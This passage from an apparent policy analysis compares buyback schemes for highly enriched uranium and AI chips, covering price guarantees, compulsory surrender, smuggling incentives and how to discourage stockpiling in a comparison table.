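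A promise to give early sellers any later, higher price is poorly suited to this purchase. The offered price is supposed to fall over time, and if rents rose sharply, the government might owe extra money to everyone who had already sold. Compulsory surrender of chips after a deadline should work for companies but not for states. The nearest substitute for states is continuing access that the coalition can withdraw, together with a shared refusal to supply chips to anyone outside the coalition.

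| Incentive | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring more to sell | Impossible for most holders; Iran and North Korea could make more | Easy while factories sell to anyone who can pay |
| Income before sale | None in storage, though a site may attract aid | About $12,800 a year for an H100 in the example |
| Replacing what was sold | Difficult, because supplier governments were collecting HEU | Easy, and newer chips are more powerful |
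| Effect of illegal demand | A bomb-seeker might pay far more, but few holders would sell to one | Chinese dealers ask up to six times American prices, which rewards smuggling |
| Effect of waiting on market value | Small, apart from changes in the uranium market | Usually a fall, but shortages can reverse it |
| Effect of waiting on danger | Little change | May rise as training needs less computing power |
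| Effect of other holders selling | Little change in the stock's usefulness | Remaining chips may earn more, and a state outside the agreement gains an advantage |
| Bargaining power of the last holder | Limited, unless the buyer has promised to remove everything | Small for a company, potentially enormous for a state |
| Main way to discourage accumulation | Pay only for old stock and control fresh fuel | Control new production before offering a price |
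| Main way to discourage waiting | Keep promises and start on hard cases early | Ban unlicensed use and let the offer fall with the chip's value |
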